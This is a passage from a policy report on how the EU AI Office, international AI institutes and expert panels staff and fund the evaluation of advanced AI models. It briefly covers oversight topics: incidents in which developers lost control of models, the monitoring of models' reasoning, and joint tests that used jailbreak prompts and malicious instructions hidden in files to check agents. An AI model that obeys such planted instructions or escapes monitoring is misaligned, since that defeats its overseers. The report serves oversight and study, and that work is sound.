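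Members serve for two years and can be reappointed. They all started together, so their terms end in mid-2028, when the Commission will have to renew or replace the whole panel. If someone leaves earlier, the Commission can choose a successor from a reserve list of applicants who met the criteria but did not get a seat. This is a better arrangement than the one for lent officials, whose governments do not have to offer a replacement.

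The Commission pays panel members only for specific tasks. When the Office asks for an opinion, the Commission can appoint one member as rapporteur to lead the work and two others as contributors. These three receive a fee under the Commission's general rules for experts, but the regulation does not fix an amount. All members can claim travel costs. Their salaries come from their regular employers, mostly universities. If each member gave ten days a year, the panel would supply 600 working days, about as much as three full-time employees. The panel can tell the Office which test to use but cannot run the tests itself.

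The panel can send the Office a qualified alert, a formal warning about a model. According to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a guide to the rules from artificialintelligenceact.eu, it can do this if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for extra duties as a systemic-risk model. A model can meet those conditions if, for instance, its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it.

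Any panel member can start work on an alert, but at least 31 of the 60 must vote for it before the panel sends it to the Office. The panel submits the alert through a secure system, with the facts and reasons. The Office can ask for more information, and it must decide how to respond within two weeks of the alert being complete. After informing the AI Board, it can demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model or request changes to it. It can also close the alert without investigating.

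Two features of the rules make alerts less likely. Members are paid only for tasks that the Office has requested, so someone who spends weeks documenting a dangerous model on their own initiative apparently does so unpaid. The panel also has no right to inspect a model. A request for information from a developer needs the backing of at least 20 members, and the Office then decides whether to pass it on. Only the rapporteur and contributors see the developer's response. Panel members will depend on the Office, published research and colleagues for most of what they know about unreleased or poorly documented models.

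The Office can more easily arrange advice that it wants. According to the European Commission's page about the panel, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, whether people can still monitor models' reasoning, and AI that improves itself. A month later the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about similar incidents and about monitoring. The timing suggests the scientists helped shape the questions, though the Commission has not said so.

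National authorities can also ask the panel for help when they check AI products on their markets. They send the Office a request explaining why they need it. The Office considers whether the panel has capacity and whether other countries will still get their share, and answers within two weeks. If it agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors. Under the AI Act, the member state may have to pay for this. Twenty such tasks at once would occupy every member, so the panel can help a small country with a difficult case but cannot replace a national team.

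### Six contracts worth €9 million

In 2025 the Office invited outside organisations to bid for the daily work of building tests, through a package of contracts titled *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (European Commission, 2025). The total was €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The Commission divided the package into six lots that organisations could bid for separately. SamuelK (2025), who works for a company that helps bidders with EU tenders, gives the value of each lot in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*. Two of the winners have said that their contracts run for three years, and the last column is based on the assumption that the rest do too.

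| Lot | Subject | Value (€ million) | Per year (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Loss of human control over AI | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 5 | Risks to society, such as discrimination | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | 1.08 | 0.36 |
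| | Total | 9.08 | 3.03 |

The contractors for lots 1 to 5 do similar work. They first hold workshops with the Office to work out, step by step, how a model could cause harm, and to set a threshold for how much help from a model would be too much. They then write new tests against that threshold, fit existing public tests into the same framework, and draw up a standard procedure and report form so that the Office can compare models. They also brief the Office regularly on new models and incidents. For more complicated work, the Office can order red-teaming, in which specialists try to make a model misbehave, or an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. The contractor for lot 6 supplies software, cloud infrastructure and a method for testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

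A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation based in California, won lot 1. According to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), its partners are SecureBio, an American group that assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, the French campaign group. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat models, Nemesys Insights for weapons risks and Equistamp for test engineering. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor for lot 4.

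SecureBio is bringing tests it has already built, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, and will design new ones where those leave gaps (SecureBio, 2026). It will also have human experts take the tests, so that the Office can compare their scores with a model's. The Commission pays a share of €600,000 a year and benefits from years of earlier work, which a new in-house team could not match at that price.

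The contract on risks to society went to a more conventional choice, Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy that had already helped the Office prepare its code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Technopolis's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) describes a team that includes the Dutch research organisation TNO, the non-profit Algorithm Audit and academics from Leiden and Oxford. SamuelK had complained that EU contracts on AI usually go to consultants who know the paperwork better than the subject. Judging by these two lots, the Commission chose specialists for the most technical risk and a consultancy it already knew, working with outside experts, for the broader subject.

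### What €3 million a year buys

If an in-house evaluator costs the Office €125,000 a year, including pension, office and equipment, the €3.03 million a year that goes to contractors would employ 24 people, more than half as many as the whole safety unit has now. A contractor has to cover its own managers, offices and idle time between projects, so a year of one person's work could easily cost the Office €200,000. At that rate, the same money pays for about 15 people. Both unit costs are assumptions, and the difference between them is what the Office pays to avoid recruiting.

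At €200,000 per person per year, lot 1 pays for three full-time staff, an average of half a person for each of the six organisations sharing the work. The organisations can draw on much more expertise than this, since staff at FAR.AI or SecureBio can ask a colleague for an afternoon's help on a hard problem. But a serious uplift study, with dozens of participants, could use up a large part of the annual budget.

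The Office has at least bought that access quickly. Bids were due on 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025), and Technopolis held its first meeting with the Office less than five months later, in January 2026. The Office has taken far longer to fill its own senior posts.

Contracts also let the Office avoid the citizenship rule. FAR.AI and SecureBio could not send their American staff to Brussels as contract agents, but they can work for the Office from the United States. SamuelK suggested, based on a chatbot's summary of the tender documents, that limits on bidders' countries did not apply to subcontractors.

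The money for the three-year contracts comes from the Digital Europe Programme, according to BABL AI. The same programme is due to pay the Office's new contract agents in 2027, and it will end about a year before the three-year contracts do. This should cause less trouble for the contractors than for the staff, because the Commission normally sets aside money for a contract when it signs and can pay it out later.

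### Evaluators who also work with AI companies

The Office shares its contractors with other governments. SecureBio had already won a contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation when the Commission chose it. In October 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute paid SaferAI about £63,500, without a competition, to review its risk assessment methods, according to *Commissioned Review of AISI’s Risk Assessment Methodologies*, a notice on Find Tender, the British government's procurement site. Sharing contractors is mostly an advantage, because governments spread the cost of developing tests and an evaluator with several public customers depends less on any one of them. SaferAI's income from the Commission did not stop it from publicly criticising the Office's staffing while it was working under lot 1. It does have an interest in the argument, because stricter enforcement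 would probably create more work for evaluators.

Work for AI companies is more awkward, since they make the models that the Office has to assess. The Commission applies different standards to panel members and contractors. Under the regulation, panel members may not have a job or contract with any AI provider that could affect their independence. The call for applicants is stricter and rules out all such contracts during the term. Members must also publish a declaration covering five years of jobs, advisory work and research funding, including money that went to their institution.

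The strict rule covers only individuals, however, and members disclose other interests in their declarations. Adam Gleave, a panel member, co-founded FAR.AI. Marius Hobbhahn, another member, co-founded Apollo Research, which now works inside OpenAI. An expert can therefore have no personal contract with an AI company even if his or her organisation has one. The Commission can avoid some conflicts of interest by giving a task to someone else. If it appoints a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf, it must also check whether this affects the person's other work for the panel.

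In its description of the tender, the Commission asks only for "suitable third-party contractors". The EU's general procurement rules allow it to reject a bidder whose other interests could harm the work, but this protection depends on a judgement about each bid. The AI Act is stricter about formal evaluations, which could lead to a fine. Any outside expert who carries one out for the Commission must be independent of all AI providers, as panel members must.

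That could exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, because they began working inside the companies in late 2026. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place in banks. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's embedded assessors. These arrangements differ from the Commission's mainly in who sets the terms and who can publish.

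| Evaluator | Who selects | Ties to AI companies | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the scientific panel | the Commission, after an open call | no job or contract with an AI provider | the Commission publishes opinions, except confidential parts |
| Contractor for the AI Office | the Commission, after a tender | case by case, under general procurement rules | the Commission keeps the new tests private |
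| METR at Anthropic | the company, by agreement | works inside the company | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| The four assessors at OpenAI | the company, by agreement | work inside the company, within an agreed scope | the assessors publish; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

METR's first months at Anthropic are a useful test of these terms. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before and that Anthropic's own risk report had understated this. Working inside the company therefore did not stop METR from contradicting it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Redactions described as "narrow" can still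 remove the most important part of a report, and here readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points they would most like to check.

A contractor for the Office would be in a stronger position in some ways, because the Commission has a legal right to documents and can evaluate a model without the developer's agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI can presumably decline to renew their arrangements with the embedded assessors. But those assessors can see models before release, a stage that the AI Act generally exempts, so they may notice a dangerous model months before the Office has any right to ask about it.

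If the Office insists on independence from every AI provider, it loses METR and Apollo for formal evaluations and must rely on people who know the newest models less well. If it relaxes the rule, a developer could find its own embedded assessor acting for the regulator, with confidential knowledge from one job that the assessor cannot properly use in the other. A rule that kept evaluators away only from companies they work with would be a reasonable compromise, but it would need a change in the law. It would still keep METR from evaluating Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies the Office most needs to examine, because METR now has agreements with both.

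The shortage of evaluators may be less severe for simpler work. The UK institute received 18 bids in 2025 for a contract on cyber and autonomy tests, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. Many of the bidders were probably not as capable as METR, but 18 willing organisations still give a regulator some choice. The Office could encourage newcomers by dividing its next tender into small lots again.

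### When the contracts end

The Office will keep much of the contractors' work after the contracts end. According to the tender notice, the new tests are to be "private to the Commission". Privacy also matters during the contracts, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. The Office should also keep the risk models, thresholds, procedures and report forms, which its own staff or a later contractor could use to repeat a test on a new model and compare the results.

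Contractors may still own the tests they already had before their contracts. SecureBio can fit its virology test into the Commission's framework, but it created the test and presumably still owns it, so the Office may need a new agreement to use later versions. Contractors' staff will also remember what is in the private tests, and some may take jobs at AI companies. The Office's own employees pose the same risk, but contracts spread the knowledge over more organisations.

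Even tests that the Office owns need people to keep them useful. Models improve until they all get nearly every question right, so someone has to write harder questions. Red-teaming depends even more on people, because the specialist adapts each attempt to the model's last answer. A report form and a list of past attempts help, but they are not enough to make the next person good at it. Without people who can do this work, the Office would own tests that were accurate in 2028 but became less informative every year after that.

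A contractor could also leave before 2028. The partners in a joint bid are normally liable together, so if SecureBio dropped out, FAR.AI and SaferAI would have to do its share or find a replacement. The Commission would be in a good legal position but might still wait months for another group that knows virology as well. The chemical weapons inspectorate regularly tests its outside laboratories before it relies on them, but the lots include no such check. The Commission chose these contractors based on their bids and will mostly learn how good they are from their work.

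Britain has tried using both in-house staff and contractors. Its institute had far more technical staff than the AI Office, yet it paid an outside organisation £2.3 million to run a fund for external evaluations between October 2024 and March 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025), another British government procurement site. The aim was "to massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite". The contract was worth about €2.8 million for just over five months, nearly as much as the Commission will spend on all six lots in a year. A strong in-house team apparently increases demand for contractors because it can use more of their work.

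The British case also suggests that the Office needs expertise among its own staff. They have to decide which risks to study, notice when a contractor's test measures the wrong thing, and defend the results against a company's lawyers, so they need to understand the tests almost as well as the people who wrote them. Contracting makes most sense for jobs with a clear product, such as new tests in virology, and for rare skills that the Office needs a few weeks a year. The Office's own employees, who can stay for up to six years and work for no one else, are better suited to running the tests, interpreting them and deciding what to do next.

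The contract agents due in 2027 could work alongside the contractors for a year or more before taking over, running the tests with them and learning why they chose each threshold. But the Commission has made that recruitment depend on two budgets. A one-year delay would leave the new staff only months with the people who built the tests, and after a two-year delay they would have to learn from the manuals.

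## The international network of AI institutes: pooling national staff

Unlike the AI Office, which can pay people from its own budget, the international network of AI institutes apparently has no budget or employees. Staff from its members' institutes do the shared work alongside their ordinary jobs, and their governments continue to pay them.

Gina Raimondo, then the US Commerce Secretary, announced the network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The members first met in San Francisco six months later. They are Australia, Canada, the European Union (represented by its AI Office), France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the statement that led to the network but did not join.

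### A forum with no payroll

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the network as a forum for technical experts. The members planned to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development, and they qualified each plan with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The statement sets no dues, creates no secretariat, and has no rules on how much staff time a member should give or how a member leaves.

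The United States became the network's first chair. According to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet from NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute, members were still to discuss the network's structure and meeting schedule in San Francisco.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a new focus on the science of measurement, with Britain as Network Coordinator. It does not mention money or staff for the role, so the work presumably falls to staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute describes itself as coordinator "in 2026" in *International consensus and open questions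 in AI evaluations*, which suggests a one-year term.

The members do not all want the same things from the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the American aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. Because each government can instruct its own people, the network does not have to settle on one set of aims, as a body with its own staff would.

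### Three institutes, one model, different scores

The network's most substantial work has been three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first in October and November 2024, before the network had formally met. Their experts met weekly and tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download.

All three teams gave the model the same school mathematics problems and the same reading questions, some of which had no answer in the text. The American team also tested it in 14 languages. Each team recorded its settings, such as the maximum answer length. The teams used two software platforms, Moonshot from Singapore and Inspect from Britain. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the scores.

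| Institute | Mathematics (% correct) | Reading (F1 score, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The F1 score combines how much of what the model answered was right with how much of the right answer it found.

To explain the gap in mathematics, the teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They had used different methods to extract the model's final answer and had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. A model that reaches the limit before stating its answer can get no credit for a problem it was about to solve.

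The reading scores differed by more than nine points for another reason. The Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. Neither approach was wrong, but they measured what the model can do with different amounts of expert help. If a law had set a limit of 80, the model would have exceeded it in the American test and stayed below it in the other two.

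### Dividing the work

For the second test, published in February 2025, the members divided the work instead of repeating it. Singapore and Japan led a study of whether safety rules hold in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the members selected 699 English prompts, many of them attempts to get help with a crime or to trick the model into ignoring its rules, and translated most of them into nine other languages. Singapore ran the prompts on two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and a third model graded the answers. Speakers of each language then graded up to about 1,400 answers per language, using a guide and a scoring tool from Singapore.

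The human graders found problems that the automated grader had missed. They disagreed with it more than 5 per cent of the time in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9 per cent) and Telugu (15 per cent). The two models' safeguards usually performed a little worse outside English, but their results stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English ones.

Britain led a parallel test of hacking ability. The test used 40 public tasks and 13,000 prompts that France had developed for its own use, with ten attempts at each. Japan and South Korea translated material, and other members helped read the records. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the members agreed on the settings and used Inspect from the start, so they spent much less time reconciling results than in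 the first test.

The third test, in July 2025, covered AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 70 contributors. Singapore again ran the main tests in the half of the project that covered fraud and leaks of private information. Two models attempted 156 tasks in each language using simulated tools. An agent passed if, for instance, it refused a criminal request or ignored a malicious instruction hidden in a file.

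The better model passed about 46 per cent of the time on average, and the other about 23 per cent. The two models used as automated graders disagreed with people in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the grader and the language. In one task the agent was asked to transfer money from stolen accounts, and the graders classed the request as harmless. In other tasks the agent started on something harmful and then stopped to ask a question. People marked this as a failure, but some of the automated graders marked it as a pass. France repeated the test with another model and rewrote the grader's instructions, while South Korea varied the size of the models and the randomness of their answers.

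In the half on hacking, the British and Australian institutes and the AI Office ran the same two sets of tasks on two models, and then each changed different settings. Most changes made little difference. Doubling the amount of text the agent could produce barely improved its results, and ten attempts at a task gave hardly more certainty than five. An institute with little computing power can therefore run such a test with half the computing and lose little.

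That was the last joint test the network had published by October 2026, as far as Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues could establish in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). In 2026 the members turned to written guidance, which takes fewer people. They completed a first best-practice document around the time of their July meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It covers points that had caused problems for the three teams in 2024, such as scoring criteria and how much to help a model perform. Individual institutes wrote the accompanying papers. In its paper, the French institute advises evaluators who are short of people and computing power to begin with light tests and go deeper only where these find something.

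### What newer members learned

Adan and colleagues used the published reports to record what each member did. The table shows their findings for the second and third tests, with their estimates of how many credited authors each member had. The February figures cover only the language study.

| Member | February 2025 | July 2025 | People credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | led, ran main tests | led, ran main tests | 12, then 12 |
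| United Kingdom | led, ran main tests | led, ran main tests | 4, then 11 |
| Japan | co-led, ran its own tests | translated and graded | 5, then 3 |
| Australia | ran its own tests | ran its own tests | 7, then 14 |
| France | supplied a test, graded | new tasks, ran its own tests | 3, then 6 |
| South Korea | translated and graded | ran its own tests | 7, then 7 |
| EU AI Office | commented | ran hacking tests | 0, then 4 |
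| Canada | translated and graded | translated and graded | 4, then 9 |
| Kenya | graded | wrote new tasks, graded | 4, then 4 |
| United States | commented | did not take part | 0, then none |

France, South Korea and the AI Office all moved from a supporting role to running models within five months. The AI Office got this practice in a shared project a year before it gained the legal power to evaluate models. The same seven Koreans and four Kenyans appear in both reports, so South Korea and Kenya kept the people who had gained the experience.

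Kenya's progress was more limited. Its staff went from grading answers in Kiswahili to writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform. The automated graders were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the Kenyan team was well placed to notice the graders' mistakes but had no control over the graders. Adan and colleagues argue that more resources on the same terms would not close this gap. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test.

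The argument is persuasive, but the evidence is thin. The reports may describe the lead institutes' work more fully than that of others, and Kenya may have preferred its role. Canada, which is much richer, also has no record of running models. Still, efficiency does conflict with training. The three teams in the first test learned a lot from getting different scores and having to find out why. When one institute runs everything with agreed settings, the results come faster, but the other members miss that lesson.

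Lending staff would be another way to learn, but the mission statement does not list it among the network's activities. The reports on the joint tests describe shared code, logs and grading guides, and none mentions people working at another member's institute. The British and American institutes have an agreement to share research and model testing, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. People move between institutes by changing jobs, as a few have between London and Brussels. A Kenyan evaluator could probably learn to run a full test in six months in Singapore. A similar stay in London would be harder because of the residence rule for its vetted jobs.

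### The 2024 pledges

At the launch in San Francisco, governments and foundations promised "more than $11 million" for research on synthetic content (images, audio, video and text made with AI), whose risks include fraud and sexual abuse imagery. NIST lists six donors. In the table, money from the Knight Foundation and the AI Safety Fund appears in the first year because neither gave a timetable, and Australia's annual sum continues for four years to match South Korea's.

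| Donor | First year ($ million) | Each of the next three years ($ million) | Four-year total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (USAID) | 3.80 | 0 | 3.80 |
| Australia (CSIRO, its science agency) | 1.42 | 1.42 | 5.68 |
| South Korea | 1.80 | 1.80 | 7.20 |
| Knight Foundation | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| AI Safety Fund | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Omidyar Network | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total | 11.27 | 3.22 | 20.93 |

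Seven of the ten members pledged nothing, and the announced total apparently includes one year of each of the other three members' pledges. Only Australia and South Korea had promised anything beyond the first year, and Australia had not committed to a set number of years.

The American pledge was the largest for the first year, making up a third of all the money and more than half of what governments offered. USAID, the foreign aid agency, made the pledge for the fiscal year ending in September 2025. The money was for safe and responsible AI in the agency's partner countries, and research on synthetic content was only one possible use. The United States closed USAID in 2025, so it probably never paid much of the pledge.

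The fact sheet lists donors' commitments, so it doesn't show how much they have paid. The network has no common fund, so each donor spends through its own programmes, and nobody in the network is responsible for reminding late donors. Australia and Canada did later lead the publication of a joint research agenda on AI-generated content in July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025). But an agenda costs little to produce, and its value depends on someone funding the research.

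### How national budgets reach the network

Members supply all the network's staff, so its capacity depends on ten separate national budgets. Britain's is the largest for which figures are available. Mint's September 2026 column *AI oversight* puts the AI Security Institute's budget at about £66 million a year and mentions £240 million that the government provided in 2025. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026. If the government spread this over four years, the institute would have £30 million more a year.

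The American institute, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, which has not changed in three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That amount is a maximum. A letter to Congress from Public Knowledge (2025) and other organisations notes that NIST "may use up to $10 million" and that Congress had cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10 per cent, which would give the agency a reason to spend less. In 2026 a $10 million loan, split over two years, brought the centre's funding to about $15 million, according to Transformer.

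The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) puts the American institute's budget at one-eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the funding. Both are about right. £66 million is roughly $89 million, which is nearly nine times $10 million and six times $15 million, so the two ratios differ mostly because of the loan. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times the staff, which would mean the American institute has at most about 80 people if the British one still has about 250.

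American funding may rise. A bill in Congress would give the centre $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. The administration asked for $28 million for fiscal year 2027, according to budget slides from NIST. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the centre struggles to recruit evaluators because they can earn much more in the private sector.

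The centre has had problems besides money. In June 2025 the Trump administration gave it a new mandate to help industry write voluntary standards and improve the security of AI systems. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and the next director resigned within months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and in October it planned to move three senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

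The effect on the joint tests was visible early. The United States helped to lead the first test as chair of the network, only commented on the second, and was absent from the third, eight months after the launch. It remained a member of the network. American officials attended the July 2025 meeting and hosted the one in San Diego, and the best-practice document builds on NIST guidance. By February 2026 the members had agreed that evaluators should explain their methods and make their results repeatable. The American centre helped to write that advice, but four months later it could no longer publish its own assessments.

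The same dependence exists in Kenya, on a much smaller scale. Adan and colleagues found that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but no publicly recorded computing power of its own. Each test report credits only four Kenyans. If one of them took another job, the network would lose a quarter of the Kenyan team it has worked with, and possibly its ability to check results in Kiswahili.

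### Cheap, quick and easy to leave

The network's main advantage is speed. Its first test was under way within six months of the announcement in Seoul, while the AI Office took about two years to reach its planned size. No parliament had to ratify a treaty. The network also costs little. If the 70 people in the third test each gave it six weeks, they contributed about nine person-years, or some €1.1 million at the €125,000 a year used earlier for an evaluator. Split among nine participants, this is small enough for the head of an institute to approve without asking a minister.

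The drawback is that a member can withdraw its staff just as easily. The Commission and the UN can normally expect some notice before a government recalls an expert, but members of the network owe each other none. The third test went ahead without the Americans because Singapore and Britain were ready to run it. But those two have led and run models in every test, and Britain is also the coordinator. If either dropped out, the network would probably have to postpone its next test until another member had built up a team. The British institute's growing budget makes this unlikely for now, but the next British government could cut that funding in a single budget.

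Relying on national employees also limits what the network can be asked to do. NIST said in February 2026 that its centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. That does little harm when members are deciding how to score a mathematics test, but it would matter a great deal if they had to judge whether an American company's model was too dangerous to release. So far the members have avoided such cases. They used downloadable models in the first two tests, did not name the models in the third, and stressed each time that the methods mattered more than the results. The joint tests have not raised the harder problem of sharing confidential access to an unreleased model with ten governments.

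The network's software has lasted better than its staffing. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are open source, so members could keep using them if either country left. In July 2025 the three institutes that tested hacking ability used a version of the tasks that the American centre had written and put online, although no American took part.

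## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

The International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI bring together experts who review published research on advanced AI and explain it to governments, but do no testing of their own. Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the AI Office's scientific panel, leads the report and co-chairs the UN panel. Governments set the two up very differently. Britain pays for the report and hosts its staff. The UN panel has 40 unpaid members, borrows staff from seven UN offices and agencies, and seeks donor support for the rest.

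### Britain's contracts with Mila

The report grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where world leaders asked for a common scientific assessment. The UK government commissioned it and published the first full edition in January 2025. In the second edition, published in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list a secretariat of nine people from Britain's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal that Bengio founded.

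Thirty-three people, most of whom work at universities and think tanks, wrote the text, rather than the secretariat. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) pays Mila to find, employ and pay writers, designers, proofreaders and copy-editors (DSIT, *International Resource*, 2025). The first contract appears in DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), and DSIT (2025) published a separate one for translation.

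| Contract | Supplier | Value | Dates | How the supplier won it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First edition | Mila | £200,000 | signed 16 August 2024 | no competition, one bid |
| Second edition | Mila | £720,000 | 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026 | direct award |
| Translation of the second edition | Acolad | up to £62,820 | 18 September 2025 to 27 February 2026 | order under an existing framework agreement |

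The first contract also covered an interim version published in May 2024, three months before the contract was signed, so Mila apparently started work without one. The second contract was worth more than three times as much. If a specialist costs £9,000 a month, £720,000 would pay for eight people for ten months, or for about a quarter of the time of 33 writers over the same period, leaving nothing for the designers. Many of the writers must therefore have relied on their regular employers for most of their income.

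DSIT gave two reasons for choosing Mila without a competition. First, DSIT considered it essential that the writers answer to Bengio, whom a minister had appointed as chair, and thought this possible only if his own organisation hired them. Second, it considered Mila the right specialist because it had the largest concentration of academic deep-learning researchers. The first reason means that Britain in effect chose Mila when it appointed Bengio. If he stepped down, most of the case for Mila would no longer apply, and DSIT would have to find a new chair and a new employer for the writers at the same time.

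Other governments have a small role. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one member of an advisory panel. The 29 include China but not the United States. The nominees gave only technical feedback, and the writers decided which of it to use. DSIT's notices mention no payments from these governments, which seem to contribute only their nominees' time.

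Nobody appears to have announced funding for a third edition. Mila's contract expired on 31 March 2026, and the minister had extended Bengio's appointment by 12 months to deliver the second edition. DSIT announced its plan for that edition in April 2025, ten months before publication, so an edition due in February 2027 would have needed a contract by about June 2026. Britain is still the most likely funder because it paid for both editions, and its outside contracts for the second came to about 1 per cent of the AI Security Institute's annual budget. But it has committed to one edition at a time, and the writers have no assurance of work after each one.

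### Forty unpaid experts

The UN panel has a firmer legal basis. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a panel of 40 people who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The terms required the Secretary-General to propose candidates after an open call and the Assembly to appoint them.

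More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The General Assembly had created the panel by consensus, but the United States asked for a recorded vote when the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The American representative objected to the "nontransparent way" of choosing them and refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The appointments went ahead, with two Americans among the 40 members. Their term runs until 11 February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington.

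Members of the UN panel are unpaid, according to the *Open Call for Candidates*. They have the status of UN experts on mission, so they must promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. They must declare financial, professional and personal interests when they apply and keep those declarations up to date. Unlike the AI Office's scientists, they may hold a job at an AI company. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms.

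Members' employers bear the cost of their unpaid work. The panel held a three-day meeting in person and over 60 online in the three months before it finished its first report, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). If 15 members attended each online meeting for 90 minutes, the meetings alone took about 290 working days of members' time, or nearly a year and a half of one person's work. A large company or a rich university can spare that time more easily than a small one. The Assembly seems to have foreseen part of the problem, since it asked donors to help with travel for participants from developing countries.

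### Staff from seven UN bodies

The Assembly gave the panel no budget and asked the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources and mandates", drawing on the whole UN system. Oweke writes that UN bodies compete for mandates on AI because donor money is shrinking, and that some governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat alone. The office still coordinates the secretariat. The panel's July report credits 21 people.

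| Home body | People | Work for the panel |
|---|---|---|
| UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | 9 | coordination, fundraising, logistics, communications |
| UN University | 3 | editing and drafting |
| UNESCO | 3 | rapporteurs |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | 2 | rapporteurs |
| UN human rights office | 2 | rapporteurs |
| UN Industrial Development Organization | 1 | rapporteur |
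| UN Department of Peace Operations | 1 | rapporteur |

The panel does not publish how much of their time these 21 people give, and most presumably have other duties. Only three of them help to write, compared with the British report's 33 writers and the 14 people who run its secretariat. The panel instructs these three on content, and the UN University manages them only for administrative purposes. This is a useful safeguard, because otherwise a manager at the UN could press a drafter to soften a sentence.

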